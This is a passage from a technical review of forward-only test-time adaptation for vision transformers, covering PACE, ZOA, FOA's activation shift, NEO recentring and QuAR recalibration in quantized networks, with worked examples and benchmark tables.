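Here $W$ is the dense random matrix and $v$ is the short vector that CMA-ES searches. The software applies the factors from right to left. In this small example, the transform turns the two numbers (3, 1) into three:

| Step | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Adds zeros until the length is a power of two | (3, 1, 0, 0) |
| $B$ | Flips the signs of randomly chosen entries | (3, −1, 0, 0) |
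| $H$ | Mixes all entries by adding and subtracting them | (2, 4, 2, 4) |
| $\Pi$ | Shuffles the entries | (2, 2, 4, 4) |
| $G$ | Multiplies each entry by its own normally distributed number, here 0.5, −1, 1.5 and 0.25 | (1, −2, 6, 1) |
| $H$ | Mixes all entries again | (6, 8, −8, −2) |
| $S$ | Rescales each entry, here by 1 | (6, 8, −8, −2) |
| Cutting | Keeps as many entries as needed | (6, 8, −8) |

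The first mixing spreads the input over all positions but leaves the repeating pattern 2, 4, 2, 4. Shuffling and random scaling break up this pattern, and the second mixing makes every output depend on all the random numbers in $G$. The earlier steps produce rows of equal length, so the last factor, $S$, makes the row lengths vary as they do in a true Gaussian matrix.

The mixing matrix $H$ is a Hadamard matrix, which contains only 1 and −1 and follows a simple rule:

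$$H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{2n} = \begin{pmatrix} H_n & H_n \\ H_n & -H_n \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because of this rule, the software can multiply by $H$ without storing it, using rounds of additions and subtractions between pairs of entries. For 32,768 entries, the next power of two above 24,576, this takes 15 rounds, or about half a million operations. Using the dense matrix would take 57 million multiplications.

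The other four factors need only one list each, for the signs, the shuffled order, the random multipliers and the scales. Four lists of 32,768 entries take 0.5 MB at four bytes per entry, compared with 216 MB for the dense matrix. Sójka and colleagues report 0.13 MB compared with 306 MB. The 306 MB follows from their count of 34,800 parameters, but 0.13 MB is only enough for about one list, so they may store the others more compactly or not count them.

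The saving did not lower accuracy in the paper's test, where PACE reached 67.0% with either matrix. PACE draws the random factors once and keeps them fixed, so the same 2,304 numbers always produce the same change to the model.

### What the subspace search gains

For each batch, CMA-ES draws 28 short vectors. The software expands each one, adds the result to the pretrained normalization parameters and runs the model once. The fitness function, the number of candidates and the final shift of the CLS token are the same as in FOA, and the device again outputs the predictions with the best score. PACE also adds a rule for stopping the search and a bank of past solutions.

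Sójka and colleagues tested these parts on ImageNet-C with a full-precision ViT-Base that went through all 15 corruptions in sequence:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 |
| FOA | 65.0 |
| Subspace search only | 66.1 |
| Subspace search with stopping | 66.3 |
| Subspace search with the bank | 67.2 |
| PACE, with stopping and the bank | 67.0 |
| ZOA with 28 passes | 66.3 |

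Searching the normalization parameters instead of the prompt added 1.1 points. With gradients, the same change added 5.9 points in Niu and colleagues' experiment, so the search probably achieves only part of the improvement that adjusting these parameters can give. The gain is also small compared with the differences between papers' results. FOA itself reached 66.6% in Chen and colleagues' continual test, more than the subspace search alone reached here.

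ZOA reached 61.5% accuracy with its usual two passes per batch. To give it the same budget as PACE, Sójka and colleagues averaged 27 perturbations per batch. This raised it to 66.3%, slightly above the subspace search alone, although ZOA also had its own store of past solutions. The complete PACE scored 0.7 points higher.

PACE led this version of ZOA by a similar margin on quantized models, scoring 65.0% against 64.7% with 8 bits and 58.1% against 57.5% with 6 bits. PACE used the same settings for every bit width. CMA-ES only ranks the candidates, so it is unaffected if quantization changes the overall scale of the loss. But Deng and colleagues lowered two-pass ZOA's learning rate from 0.0005 at 8 bits to 0.0002 at 6 bits. The 28-pass version used one learning rate for all models, so tuning the rate separately for 6 bits might narrow the gap there.

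### Why the "best" directions did worse

If a few hundred directions hold most of the gradient variance, searching them should work better than searching random ones, but accuracy fell from 67.0% to 64.8% when Sójka and colleagues tried it. They replaced the random matrix with the principal components of the gradients, the directions along which the gradients vary most. Accuracy fell even though they computed these components with backpropagation on the test corruptions themselves, which a deployed device could not do.

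They attribute this to ill-conditioning, which means that the fitness changes much more sharply along some directions than along others. To measure it, they moved a distance $\delta$ both ways along each axis of the search space and estimated the curvature:

$$c_i \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(\delta e_i) - 2\mathcal{L}(0) + \mathcal{L}(-\delta e_i)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $e_i$ is a step of length one along axis $i$. On pixelated images, the largest curvature was 710 times the smallest for the principal components, but only 1.61 times for Fastfood. To change the loss by the same amount, a step would have to be about 27 times as long along the flattest principal component as along the steepest. CMA-ES can stretch its sampling distribution to match, but at its default learning rates it adapts too slowly for this to help within one corruption.

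This explanation is plausible, but the measurement does not establish it, because curvature along the axes depends on how the axes are turned. The function $x^2 + 100y^2$ has curvatures of 2 and 200 along its own axes. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, both curvatures are 101, but the function is the same and searching it with a round cloud is just as hard. Random directions also mix steep and flat ones, so their curvatures look alike even if the slice contains some very steep and very flat directions.

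The starting step size might also matter. If both matrices preserve length, a step among the principal components moves the parameters mostly in directions that affect the model, while a random step of the same length moves them mostly in harmless directions. The first candidates in the principal-component search could then disturb the model too much. Tuning the step size separately for that search would test this.

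### Stopping and restarting the search

Sójka and colleagues found that most of the improvement comes early in each corruption, with later batches adding less and less. PACE therefore stops searching when the mean $m$ of the candidates moves only a little relative to its length:

$$\frac{\lVert m^{(t)} - m^{(t-1)} \rVert}{\lVert m^{(t-1)} \rVert} < \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = 0.045.$$

The device then adds the expanded mean to the model's parameters and uses a single forward pass per batch. In the ImageNet-C test, PACE searched on 50.6% of the batches, which cut the running time roughly in half.

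They interpret a small ratio as a sign that the search has converged. But the mean starts at zero, so the ratio can also fall because the mean has moved away from its starting point. If the mean took steps of equal length in unrelated directions, it would be about $\sqrt{t}$ step lengths from the start after $t$ batches. The ratio would then fall below 0.045 after about 500 batches without the search converging.

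The results with another threshold fit this wandering pattern fairly well. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.125 reduced the share of batches with a search from 50.6% to 4.8%, a factor of 10.5. Random wandering would give a factor of 7.7, and movement in a straight line 2.8. The rule may therefore work partly as a timer, which can still save computation because the early batches matter most. But stopping too soon lowers accuracy, which was only 61.5% with the higher threshold. Keeping the original threshold but using six candidates instead of 28 gave 61.8% in less time.

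The search has to start again when conditions change. PACE detects this from the activations of the model's stem, the part that turns the picture into tokens. The stem comes before all the adapted parameters, so its activations depend only on the incoming pictures. The software keeps a running average of their means and variances,

$$\bar\phi^{(t-1)} = \beta\,\phi^{(t-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\bar\phi^{(t-2)}, \qquad \beta = 0.8,$$

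where $\phi^{(t)}$ contains the statistics of batch $t$. It then compares the new batch with this average:

$$U = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{i=1}^{J} \Bigl[ \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\bar\phi_i^{(t-1)} \,\Vert\, \phi_i^{(t)}\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\phi_i^{(t)} \,\Vert\, \bar\phi_i^{(t-1)}\bigr) \Bigr].$$

The sum runs over the $J$ coordinates of the stem's output. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If each coordinate is normally distributed, the bracket equals

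$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2 + (\bar\mu - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\bar\mu - \mu)^2}{2\bar\sigma^2} - 1.$$

Deng and colleagues use the same test but leave out the constants that add up to −1. Without them, two identical batches would score 1, well above the paper's example threshold of 0.1, so the code presumably includes them.

PACE restarts the search when $U$ exceeds 0.03. If the variances stay the same, this threshold corresponds to a typical change in the means of about 17% of a standard deviation. Accuracy was 67.0% with thresholds of 0.02 and 0.03, and 66.6% with 0.1. A threshold of 0.01 lowered it to 65.9%, which Sójka and colleagues attribute to restarting too often for the search to make progress. With a threshold of 1.5, which is probably too high to detect most changes, accuracy was 63.0%.

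The running average stays fixed once the search has stopped. This is useful for the outdoor camera at dusk, when each batch is only slightly darker than the one before. The batches eventually differ a lot from the fixed average, whereas an average that kept updating would stay close to each new batch.

### Keeping past solutions

A vision model that has adapted to fog should not have to start over when fog returns. When ZOA and PACE detect a shift, both save what they have learned, but they use it differently.

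ZOA stores the change $\Delta_j = \theta_j - \theta_0$ between the adapted parameters and the original ones, and adds a weighted sum of the stored changes to the model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j \Delta_j + \tilde\theta.$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to one, and $\tilde\theta$ is a new change for the current conditions. ZOA perturbs the weights and $\tilde\theta$ together, so it can learn both from the same two forward passes. On a foggy evening, for example, it could combine the changes it learned in daytime fog and in low light.

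Adding a new entry reduces the weights of the old ones, which would suddenly change the model. ZOA compensates by adjusting $\tilde\theta$ so that the total stays the same. The new entry's starting weight strongly affects the results. On an 8-bit ResNet-50, Deng and colleagues obtained 35.0% with their formula for this weight, 29.9% with a very small weight and 19.6% with a very large one.

ZOA stores at most 32 changes. When the store is full, it finds the two most similar changes and deletes the older one. To test this over a long stream, Deng and colleagues saved a change every 30 batches. Keeping all 4,015 gave 62.2% accuracy and took 86.2 MB, while keeping 32 by this rule gave 61.3% and took 0.7 MB. Deleting the oldest change and deleting one at random both did worse, and one of them reached only 50.2%, below the unadapted model's 54.2%.

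PACE stores the mean of each finished search in a bank. After a shift, it tries every stored mean on the current batch and starts the new search from the one with the best fitness. The bank holds up to 30 means, so this takes up to 30 extra forward passes for that batch and none afterwards. Each mean has 2,304 numbers, so a full bank takes about 0.26 MB. When the bank overflows, PACE discards the mean that is most similar on average to the others.

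The bank helps even when no corruption repeats. In the test above, it raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.2% without stopping and from 66.3% to 67.0% with stopping. Some corruptions, such as the three kinds of noise, resemble one another, so a solution for one is probably a good starting point for a similar one.

Both papers also repeat the whole sequence of corruptions. Sójka and colleagues ran it five times on the full-precision ViT-Base:

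| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA | 65.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| ZOA, 2 passes | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| ZOA, 28 passes | 66.3 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| PACE | 67.0 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 67.8 |

PACE improved by 0.8 points, mostly by the second round, and then levelled off. FOA improved by 1.4 points without storing any past solutions, so higher accuracy in later rounds is not by itself evidence that storing them helps.

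The evidence for ZOA's store is clearer. Deng and colleagues found that with the store, accuracy on the 8-bit ViT-Base rose from 59.7% in the first round to 62.8% in the tenth, compared with 60.2% without it. On the 6-bit model, accuracy with the store rose from 54.3% to 56.3%. But these rounds repeat the same benchmark. A camera would capture new images each time the fog returned, so the store might help less.

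### The price of writing to parameters

Unlike FOA, PACE has to write a new set of normalization parameters for each of its 28 candidates, and ZOA writes a perturbed set and then an updated one for each batch. Neither method can run on a chip with its parameters wired into the circuit unless the designers leave the normalization parameters writable. Even when these parameters are writable, developers often merge batch normalization into the neighbouring convolution before deploying a convolutional network, which leaves no separate scales and offsets to adjust.

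A small subspace can also be useful without writing to any parameters. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, apply CMA-ES to the final feature vector $z$, just before the classifier:

$$z_{\text{adapted}} = z + V_k\, p.$$

The columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ main directions in which features vary on training pictures, and CMA-ES searches for the $k$ numbers in $p$ that give the lowest entropy. The method, ELaTTA, runs the main network once per picture and reruns only the classifier for each candidate. It can restart the search for every picture, so a confident mistake on one does not affect the next. However, it cannot remove damage outside those $k$ directions, and it corrects the features only after they have passed through the whole network.

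## Shifting the final features toward the training data

ELaTTA searches for a correction to a picture's final features, but a correction can also be computed directly. If fog moves every picture's final CLS token by roughly the same vector, the average token on foggy pictures differs from the average on clean ones by about that vector, and subtracting the difference from each foggy picture's token undoes the shift. Niu and colleagues call this back-to-source activation shifting. FOA applies it to each candidate prompt's features before scoring the predictions, but it also works without a prompt search.

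### How the shift works

Before deployment, the developers record $\mu_N^S$, the mean of the last layer's CLS token on source pictures. In use, the software keeps a running mean of the same token and updates it with each batch $\mathcal{X}_t$:

$$\mu_N(t) = \alpha\, \mu_N(\mathcal{X}_t) + (1-\alpha)\, \mu_N(t-1), \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Just before the classifier head, it adds the difference between the two means to every picture's token:

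$$d_t = \mu_N^S - \mu_N(t), \qquad \mathbf{e}_N^0 \leftarrow \mathbf{e}_N^0 + \gamma\, d_t, \qquad \gamma = 1.$$

A step size $\gamma$ of 1 moves the centre of the test features onto the centre of the source features. The correction needs no labels, loss or extra forward pass.

Suppose the token has only two numbers, and the classifier outputs "dog" if the first is larger and "cat" if the second is. Clean pictures of dogs give $(3, 1)$ and clean pictures of cats give $(1, 3)$, so the source mean is $(2, 2)$. Fog adds $(-1.5, 1.5)$ to every token. This moves the dogs to $(1.5, 2.5)$, where they are misclassified as "cat", and the cats to $(-0.5, 4.5)$. With equal numbers of both, the stream's mean is $(0.5, 3.5)$ and the correction is $(1.5, -1.5)$, which returns the dogs to $(3, 1)$ and the cats to $(1, 3)$.

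The head of ViT-Base is linear, so it computes the class scores as $W\mathbf{e} + b$. Adding $d$ to the token adds $Wd$ to the scores, so each of the 1,000 class scores changes by an amount that is the same for every picture in the batch. In the example, "dog" gains 1.5 and "cat" loses 1.5. The shift can cancel a bias toward certain classes, but it cannot correct errors that vary from picture to picture.

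The shift therefore does not strictly require access to activations. The software could compute $Wd$ as the difference between the average class scores on source pictures and on the stream. Log-probabilities would also work, because for any one picture they differ from the scores by the same amount for every class. Customers of a remote service could thus apply the shift themselves, provided the service returns probabilities for all classes and does not round the small ones to zero. Niu and colleagues do not test this.

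### Batch normalization and steering vectors

The idea is older than vision transformers. In a convolutional network, a batch normalization layer uses its recorded mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to transform each value $x$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; s\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + o,$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the learned scale and offset and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On corrupted pictures, the recorded values no longer match the data. The remedy is to replace them with the mean and variance of the test pictures. Yanghao Li and colleagues proposed this for moving a network to a new kind of image, and in 2020 two groups, led by Zachary Nado and Steffen Schneider, studied it on corrupted pictures.

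Shifting the features can greatly improve accuracy. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted pictures from ten classes. Average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 78.0%, and accuracy on pictures with altered contrast rose from 33.9% to 86.9%. However, accuracy on JPEG-compressed pictures fell from 73.1% to 71.4%.

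Vision transformers have no recorded statistics to replace, because their normalization layers rescale each token by its own mean and spread. Any coordinate can still be too high on every foggy picture. Correcting that requires comparing its values across pictures, which activation shifting does at one point in the network, and only for the mean.

Niu and colleagues also drew on steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its style or make its answers more truthful. Researchers usually find the direction of a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for one set of examples, such as false statements, from those for a contrasting set, such as true statements. They choose the examples, so the direction has an intended meaning, and they also choose how strongly to apply it. Activation shifting adds a vector in the same way but takes both its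 direction and its length from an unlabelled stream, so the vector contains whatever has changed, including the mix of classes. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used contrasting prompts to find steering directions for traits such as sycophancy. In AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that plain instructions in the prompt controlled language models better than the steering methods they compared, but an image classifier cannot take such instructions.

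### What the shift adds to FOA

On ImageNet-C, the shift alone raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5% to 59.1% with one forward pass per image. TENT reached 59.6% with backpropagation. When added to the full prompt search, the shift raised accuracy only from 65.4% to 66.3%. The search already favours prompts that bring the activations' means close to the source means, which leaves less to correct. Niu and colleagues consider the shift most useful early in the stream, before the search has found a good prompt.

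The running mean is essential when pictures arrive one at a time. Without it, the mean of a batch of one is the picture's own token, so the shift moves every token to the source mean. The model then gives the same answer for every picture, and accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 59.0% with the running mean. An averaging factor of $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the estimate about as precise as a plain average over $(2-\alpha)/\alpha = 19$ pictures. That seems to be enough, since batches of 16 without a running mean also gave 59.0%.

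The shift alone improved accuracy but raised the calibration error from 10.5% to 12.7%, probably because of underconfidence. In batches of two without a running mean, the calibration error was 52.4% and accuracy was 56.9%. That error exceeds the 43.1% share of wrong answers, so some of it must be underconfidence, as with the unadapted model on fog. Underconfidence makes sense here because subtracting the mean of two tokens leaves each with only half of their difference, which makes the class scores more alike.

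The effect should be much weaker when the mean is well estimated, but the shift still removes any confidence that came from a bias toward certain classes. It also does not restore the spread of the features if corruption has made them more alike. The ablations are consistent with this explanation. When the search used only the source statistics, adding the shift raised the calibration error from 9.4% to 9.9%. When the search also minimized entropy, which makes the model more confident, the error was 3.3% without the shift and 3.2% with it.

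### NEO: recentring at the origin

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, leave out the source mean. Their method subtracts the running mean of the test features, which centres them at the origin. For batch $B_i$, with $h$ for the network up to the classifier head, it computes

$$\tilde\mu \leftarrow \frac{i-1}{i}\,\tilde\mu + \frac{1}{i}\,\mathrm{Avg}(h(B_i)), \qquad y = W\bigl(h(B_i) - \tilde\mu\bigr) + b.$$

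All batches count equally, so there is no averaging factor to choose. The device stores one vector of 768 numbers and a counter, and needs no source images.

The argument for the method begins by splitting the features of a corrupted picture $\tilde x$ from class $c$ into four parts:

$$h(\tilde x) = h(x) + \Delta_G + \Delta_c + \delta.$$

Here $h(x)$ are the features of the clean picture, $\Delta_G$ is the shift common to all pictures, $\Delta_c$ is the additional shift shared by pictures of the same class, and $\delta$ is the remainder for this picture. Murphy and colleagues measured how much each part matters by comparing the features of 50,000 pictures with and without Gaussian noise. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

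| Corrupted features | Average cosine similarity to clean features |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.44 |
| Minus the common shift | 0.51 |
| Minus the common and class shifts | 0.64 |
| Centred at the origin | 0.49 |

The common shift accounts for most of the improvement, and centring at the origin does almost as well without any clean pictures. But the improvement in cosine similarity overstates the practical benefit. The unadapted model classifies 57.0% of these pictures correctly despite the similarity of −0.44, and NEO raises this only to 57.7%. Much of the common shift must therefore change all class scores by similar amounts, which does not affect their ranking.

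Centring the features at the origin matches the common shift only if the clean features have a mean near zero. Murphy and colleagues justify this assumption with neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. When training continues long after a network fits its training data, the features of each class contract toward a single point. These points end up at equal distances and angles from one another around a common centre, and the classifier's weights line up with them. In an idealized model that treats the features as free variables, cross-entropy training with weight regularization and balanced classes puts that centre at the origin. Then $\mu_G = 0$, and the common shift is $\Delta_G = \tilde\mu_G - \mu_G = \tilde\mu_G$.

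Real models match this picture only partly. One measure of collapse, which compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, should approach zero but is 0.51 for ViT-Base. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, object that the centre of the features need not lie at the origin, because the last normalization layer adds learned offsets. They estimate that in ViT-Base the centre's distance from the origin is 42% of the typical distance between the centre and a class's features. However, they estimated the centre from the classifier's weights and one synthetic image per class, not from real photographs.

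An error in the centre matters less than one would expect from these numbers. Leaving out the source mean changes the score of class $c$ by $w_c \cdot \mu^S$, where $w_c$ is that class's row of $W$, which is harmless if the change is similar for all classes. This seems to be the case for ViT-Base, where NEO and FOA's shift produce almost the same average gain on ImageNet-C.

### Results and running costs

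Murphy and colleagues compared NEO with seven other methods, using 512 images per corruption. NEO raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, compared with 58.4% for FOA and 56.3% for TENT. The short stream favors NEO, which gains little after the first 64 images, while the other methods have only eight batches to learn from. On the full benchmark, FOA with 28 candidates reached 66.3%.

The gains on other models and datasets were similar or smaller. ViT-Small rose from 39.6% to 43.2% and ViT-Large from 61.1% to 63.1%. ViT-Base gained 1.1 points on the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Calibration improved or stayed the same in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, so recentring does not always worsen calibration, although the FOA ablation might suggest that it does.

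*Tempora* (2026), a separate evaluation, found that NEO raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 39.0%, while replacing the batch normalization statistics raised it to 39.6%. On the undamaged photographs of ImageNet-V2, NEO left accuracy unchanged at 63.2%, as it should. Similarly, *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) reports that its feature correction, TALOR, changed ViT-Base's accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.12 points.

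Equal weighting hurts when conditions change, because the mean still includes all the earlier pictures. NEO-Continual therefore uses a fading average, as FOA does, but this average starts from zero and can be slow to build up. After eight batches with a factor of 0.1, it has covered only $1 - 0.9^8 = 57\%$ of the shift. In a test with 512 pictures per corruption, accuracy was 55.1% with this factor and 56.6% with a factor of 0.5. Accuracy was 53.3% with a factor of zero, which leaves the model unadapted, and about 57.0% with ordinary NEO.

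On a Jetson Orin Nano, NEO was the only method tested that increased neither running time nor peak memory over the unadapted model. Results were similar on a Raspberry Pi 4B, although two of the gradient-based methods needed too much memory to run there. Murphy and colleagues also report that NEO used 63% less inference time and 9% less memory than other adaptation methods, though it cannot make the model itself faster.

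### When one shift is not enough

In the example with dogs and cats, suppose the corruption affects only dogs and moves them from $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 4)$, while cats stay at $(1, 3)$. The stream's mean is again $(0.5, 3.5)$, so the correction is still $(1.5, -1.5)$. It moves the dogs to $(1.5, 2.5)$, where they are still misclassified, and the cats to $(2.5, 1.5)$, where they are now misclassified too. The method cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one because the mean is the same in both.

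A single vector can describe some real corruptions better than others. The table compares NEO's gains with those of the full FOA, which can also change how the model processes each image.

| Corruption | Gain from NEO (points) | Gain from FOA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 25.6 | 35.1 |
| Fog | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.0 | 16.7 |
| Zoom blur | 2.7 | 12.9 |
| Glass blur | 2.6 | 21.1 |
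| Gaussian noise | 0.7 | 4.7 |

NEO achieves about 70% of FOA's gain on contrast and fog, which fade every picture in much the same way, but only 12% on glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels and destroys different details in different pictures. FOA had far more pictures to adapt on, but more pictures would hardly have helped NEO. Contrast alone accounts for almost half of NEO's average gain on ViT-Base, but the gain on contrast was only 3.7 points for ViT-Small and 3.2 for ViT-Large.

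NEO is also limited because it corrects only the network's final features. On ResNet-50, it raised average accuracy from 23.7% to 25.7%, while a version that also updated the batch normalization layers reached 31.5%. The gap was much larger on fog, where NEO reached 33.0% and the other version reached 56.1%. Corrections at intermediate layers can evidently repair damage that a final shift cannot, but they can also do harm. On Gaussian noise, the version with batch normalization updates reduced accuracy from 21.0% to 13.9%, while NEO raised it to 23.1%.

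A shift can also cause errors when the images are not corrupted. If the camera records only clean images of dogs for a while, the stream's mean is $(3, 1)$ and the correction is $(-1, 1)$. This moves a typical dog to $(2, 2)$, exactly on the boundary, and a slightly cat-like dog to the wrong side. Hwang and colleagues point out that larger batches do not help if one class fills them, because their statistics then reflect the class rather than the corruption.

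However, Murphy and colleagues found that adapting on 50 pictures from a single class improved accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than three points. Neural collapse can explain this. Suppose the estimated mean contains the common shift plus $m_c$, the offset of the one class present. Subtracting $m_c$ lowers the score of class $c$. Because the classes lie at equal angles to one another, it also raises the scores of all the others by the same small amount, so their ranking does not change. The subtraction harms accuracy on class $c$, which the test did not measure.

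In a stream sorted by class, the class currently appearing is at risk. NEO's equal weighting limits the damage because a new class soon makes up only a small share of the mean. This fits a test by Cha and colleagues, in which NEO's accuracy on a 6-bit ViT-Base fell from 51.4% to 51.2% when the stream was almost completely sorted.

If classes move differently, a method can estimate a mean for each one. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, do this with ADAPT for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names. ADAPT starts each class mean $\mu_k$ from the class's text description and updates it with the 16 most confidently classified pictures of that class. It assumes that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so it can compute a score for features $x$ without any search:

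$$\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

It then combines this score with CLIP's original prediction and the picture's similarity to the stored ones. On ImageNet-C, ADAPT raised CLIP's accuracy from 25.5% to 28.6%.

The class means depend on the model's own predictions, so mistakes can reinforce themselves. Without the stored pictures, updating the means and covariance lowered accuracy to 9.6%. A common mean avoids this problem because it doesn't use predictions. It also needs much less data. NEO gets most of its benefit from the first 64 pictures, which can cover at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

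## Correcting activations inside quantized networks

NEO and FOA's shift correct an image's features just before the classifier. In a quantized model, the activations have already passed through dozens of quantizers by then, each rounding them to a grid that the developers fixed using clean images. If a corruption moves or narrows the activations, they no longer fit those grids, and a correction at the end cannot restore differences that rounding has erased. Several recent methods therefore correct the activations at intermediate points in the network.

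### How a fixed grid loses information

A quantizer rounds each activation to the nearest point on a grid and stores that point's integer code. The scale sets the grid's spacing, and the zero-point sets its position. Clipping replaces any code outside the allowed range with the nearest code inside it.

In this example, a 3-bit quantizer has codes from −4 to 3, a scale of 1 and a zero-point of 0. The table shows one channel (one coordinate of the activations) for four pictures.

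| Condition | Values | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.4, 0.6, 1.6, 2.6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Values halved | −0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Values raised by 2 | 1.6, 2.6, 3.6, 4.6 | 2, 3, 3, 3 |

On clean pictures, the codes distinguish four cases, which is two bits of information. When a corruption halves the values, the codes distinguish only two cases, so the channel loses one bit. When a corruption raises the values by 2, clipping gives three of the pictures the same code.

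Halving the values would lose almost no information in a full-precision model, because the spacing of floating-point numbers shrinks along with the values. A later layer could double them to recover the originals. In the quantized network, doubling the codes 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 0, 2, 2, which still does not separate the first picture from the second, so the doubling has to happen before the quantizer.

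Cha and colleagues express the loss for a channel in bits as

$$b = \log_2 \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the channel's standard deviation on clean pictures and $\sigma_t$ is its standard deviation in use. If the channel originally occupied $L$ levels, its codes can carry at most $\log_2 L - b$ bits about the right class.

In the models tested, all channels at a given point share one scale and one zero-point, so changing the scale cannot repair channels that have narrowed by different amounts. When Rehan and colleagues changed the scale in an 8-bit convolutional network, accuracy on corrupted pictures fell from 50.4% to 50.0%.

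### How much quantization worsens a shift

Quantization costs far more accuracy on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. Cha and colleagues measured this for ViT-Base at five precisions, using 5,000 pictures for each condition:

| Precision | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 84.3 | 55.6 | 28.7 |
| W8A8 | 84.1 | 54.4 | 29.8 |
| W6A6 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 35.1 |
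| W4A4 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 35.6 |
| W3A3 | 76.8 | 28.4 | 48.4 |

Going from full precision to 3 bits costs 7.5 points on clean pictures and 27.2 points on corrupted ones.

The rows differ in quantization tool as well as in the number of bits. The 8-bit and 6-bit models come from PTQ4ViT, and the 4-bit and 3-bit models from AdaLog. When Cha and colleagues used AdaLog at 6 bits, the unadapted model reached 54.8% on ImageNet-C, almost as much as at full precision. Most of the loss at W6A6 therefore comes from PTQ4ViT, not from the bit width. Many papers on forward-only adaptation use this PTQ4ViT model as their 6-bit test case, and switching to AdaLog would improve its accuracy by about seven points without any adaptation.

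Activation precision matters much more than weight precision. With AdaLog, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 53.9% when weights and activations were both 8-bit (W8A8) and 54.1% when only the weights were reduced to 4 bits. It fell to 47.3% when the activations were also reduced to 4 bits.

### Two explanations

Deng and colleagues, who developed ZOA, analysed a linear model $y = Wx$ with weights between $-a$ and $a$. Rounding the weights to $n$ bits puts the grid points $2a/(2^n - 1)$ apart, and each weight's rounding error has a variance of one twelfth of that distance squared. The corruption adds random noise $\delta$ to the input, independent of the picture. Rounding then raises the expected squared error by

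$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \frac{h\,a^2}{3\,(2^n - 1)^2}\,\bigl(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_x + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_\delta\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the number of outputs, and the two traces are the total variances of the clean input and the noise. The extra loss is roughly proportional to $1/2^{2n}$, so it quadruples with each bit removed. (The formula in the paper has an additional factor for the number of inputs, which comes from a slip in the proof and does not affect this scaling.)

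The term with $\Sigma_x$ is present even without a corruption, so only the term with $\Sigma_\delta$ describes an effect of the shift. The analysis also rounds only the weights. It predicts that going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights multiplies the extra loss by 289, but with AdaLog this change did not reduce accuracy. The extra loss from the weights was presumably so small that multiplying it by 289 had no visible effect on accuracy.

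Rounding the activations in the same linear model would add an error that does not depend on the corruption. The shift must therefore make real models more sensitive to rounding in some other way. Cha and colleagues propose that it narrows the decision margin, the difference between the highest class score and the next highest. In the full-precision ViT-Base, the average margin fell from 3.78 on clean pictures to 2.05 on corrupted ones, while the rounding error of the activations changed by about 3% at most.

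An error of the same size can therefore change more answers. At 8 bits, quantization turned 1.1% of predictions from right to wrong on clean pictures and 3.8% on corrupted ones. At 3 bits, where the rounding error is about seven times as large, it turned 10.2% and 29.7% wrong. This explains the growing drop well without requiring any channel to lose levels.

The other part of their explanation is the loss of quantization levels. In the last four layers of the 6-bit model, 20.6% of the channels lost at least half a bit on corrupted pictures, and 4.8% lost at least a full bit. All the channels that lost half a bit or more were at quantizers with no normalization layer directly before them. Clipping played almost no role at 6 bits, where it affected at most 0.1% of the values.

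### QuAR: recalibrating before the quantizer

Cha and colleagues' method, quantizer-aligned recalibration (QuAR), adjusts each channel just before a quantizer to move its mean and standard deviation back toward their values on clean images. It does this in the last four of ViT-Base's 12 layers, at four points per layer: before and after the step that mixes information between tokens, and at the two stages of the step that processes each token separately.

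The developers first record the source mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of every channel at these 16 points, using 12,800 unlabelled clean pictures. In use, the software keeps running values $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ for the incoming pictures. They start at the source values, and every batch counts equally. QuAR then replaces each activation $x$ with

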